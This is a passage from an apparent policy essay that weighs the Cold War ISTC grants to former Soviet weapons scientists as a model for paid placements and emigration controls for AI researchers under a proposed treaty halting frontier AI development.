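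GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) explains how the grants worked. A team of scientists wrote a proposal for peaceful research, such as a cancer drug or a way to make reactors safer. Their institute sent it to their government, which had to approve the project and certify the scientists' weapons experience. The centre then passed it to the funding countries. American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year from the two centres and recommended rejecting any project on which fewer than half of the scientists had been senior weapons scientists. They also checked for military uses and turned down, for example, a rocket for launching several satellites at once because it could have launched several warheads.

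The centres paid the money directly into successful applicants' personal bank accounts, so the institute's director couldn't keep it. A senior scientist received $20–22 a day, tax-free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Grants also covered equipment and trips to conferences abroad.

By March 1996 the programme had paid part of the salaries of about 12,500 scientists and engineers, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). By 2013 the ISTC had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). The ISTC's own figures to the end of 2017 show $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists, an average of about $7,500 each for their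 whole time in the programme.

But the grants paid for only part of a scientist's time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for four and a half months or less, and some for only a few days. Auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year. Nobody knew what share of the target group the money reached, since estimates of the number of senior weapons scientists ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. Four biological weapons institutes run by Russia's defence ministry never applied.

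The results are even harder to measure. In 1996 the National Research Council concluded that the centre had met its main goal, which was to offer peaceful work. That is easier to achieve than keeping people from selling their skills. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) credited the centre with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home, but many of them might have stayed anyway.

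The best available comparison comes from Ball and Gerber's survey, in which half of the respondents had received Western grants. Only 12% of grant recipients would consider working in one of the four countries, compared with 25% of those without a grant. These figures are not fully consistent with the 21% reported for the whole sample, since two equal groups would average 18.5%. Ball concluded that the programmes worked.

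The grants may well have helped, but the survey can't show by how much, because they weren't awarded at random. A scientist who won one was probably better connected in the West and had better prospects at home, either of which would make Iran less tempting. The American programme that ran the ISTC grants also paid for the survey. Even so, a difference of 13 percentage points is large, and it is easy to believe that a scientist earning five times the average wage is less likely to seek work from a foreign government.

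Programmes like this can also lose their purpose. A 2007 GAO review of a similar American programme found that the money was helping institutes recruit young scientists, who had no Soviet weapons experience to sell. Programmes can lose political support too. Russia decided to leave the ISTC once the country was richer, although Matthew Bunn of Harvard told The Moscow Times (2011) that the centre had been a lifeline in the 1990s. In January 2026 the United States ordered its withdrawal from the sister centre in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

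### What it would cost for AI researchers

MIRI proposes paid placements in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for a non-party state to hire. Reliable averages for frontier researchers' pay in 2026 are hard to find, but it is clearly far higher than the Russian grants. Those grants paid $22 a day, or $5,500 for a year of 250 working days. Sam Altman said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and one such bonus would have paid for about 18,000 years of work at the grant rate.

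Half pay for 10,000 AI researchers, as in the earlier example, would cost $2.5 billion a year. All the research grants the ISTC paid in more than two decades would cover less than three months of that. The coalition could afford it, since a single leading company spends several times as much on computing in a year. The cost might be much lower, because a halt would eliminate the frontier jobs that now push salaries up.

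Paid placements would do little against a rich and determined recruiter, because the coalition has to pay everyone who might leave, while the recruiter pays only those who do. For the same $2.5 billion, a non-party state could offer 25 people $100 million each, and the coalition can't match that offer without knowing who has received it.

Research placements could do more than payments for people who are bored, bitter or short of work. The National Research Council thought international recognition helped Russian scientists feel that their work still had meaning, and an AI researcher whose career has just become illegal may need the same. A placement also keeps her in regular contact with colleagues who would notice if she left. Good research jobs with plenty of permitted computing might persuade more people to stay than large payments for not working.

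### Leaving before the rules take effect

Leaving is easiest while it is still legal. The Michigan study can't show how many people would leave before a restriction took effect, because nobody expected the change in the law, and studies of scientists leaving ahead of an announced restriction are hard to find. Migration among the general population suggests that the effect can be large. About 30,000 people fled East Germany in July 1961, roughly 50% more than in June, amid fears that the border would close. The government closed it overnight in August, without warning.

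Governments would negotiate a treaty in public for months or years, and MIRI recommends introducing it in phases, starting with transparency and building up to firm commitments. This gradual process is sensible for building trust, but it gives researchers plenty of notice. Suppose the negotiations last two years, and during that time each of 1,000 researchers has a 2% yearly chance of leaving, up from 0.5%. About 40 would leave before the agreement began, as many as would leave in eight years at the lower rate.

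Congress could make it a crime for American citizens abroad to continue the work after a certain date, but the constitution forbids punishing them for anything that was legal when they did it. The law probably would not apply to anyone who had already given up American citizenship.

Other researchers would never come to the United States in the first place. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Chinese-origin researchers rose from 29% of the authors sampled at NeurIPS in 2019 to nearly half in 2022, while the share of authors working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. More of the Chinese researchers were apparently choosing to stay in China. Tighter visas and the pandemic probably contributed, so these figures are weak evidence of how people respond to controls. But a student who expects to be put on an American register may choose a university elsewhere, and American labs would have no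 record of her.

Before it published any rules, China reduced the problem by privately telling selected specialists that they needed permission to travel. Democracies would find that hard to copy, but they could order labs to preserve their staff and training records as soon as talks began. Those records would help intelligence agencies work out who had left and which of them had worked together, so the agencies would know whom to look for, although the order wouldn't stop anyone from leaving. Governments could also open the paid placements well before the ban, so that researchers heard about new jobs before they learned that their current work was about to become a crime.
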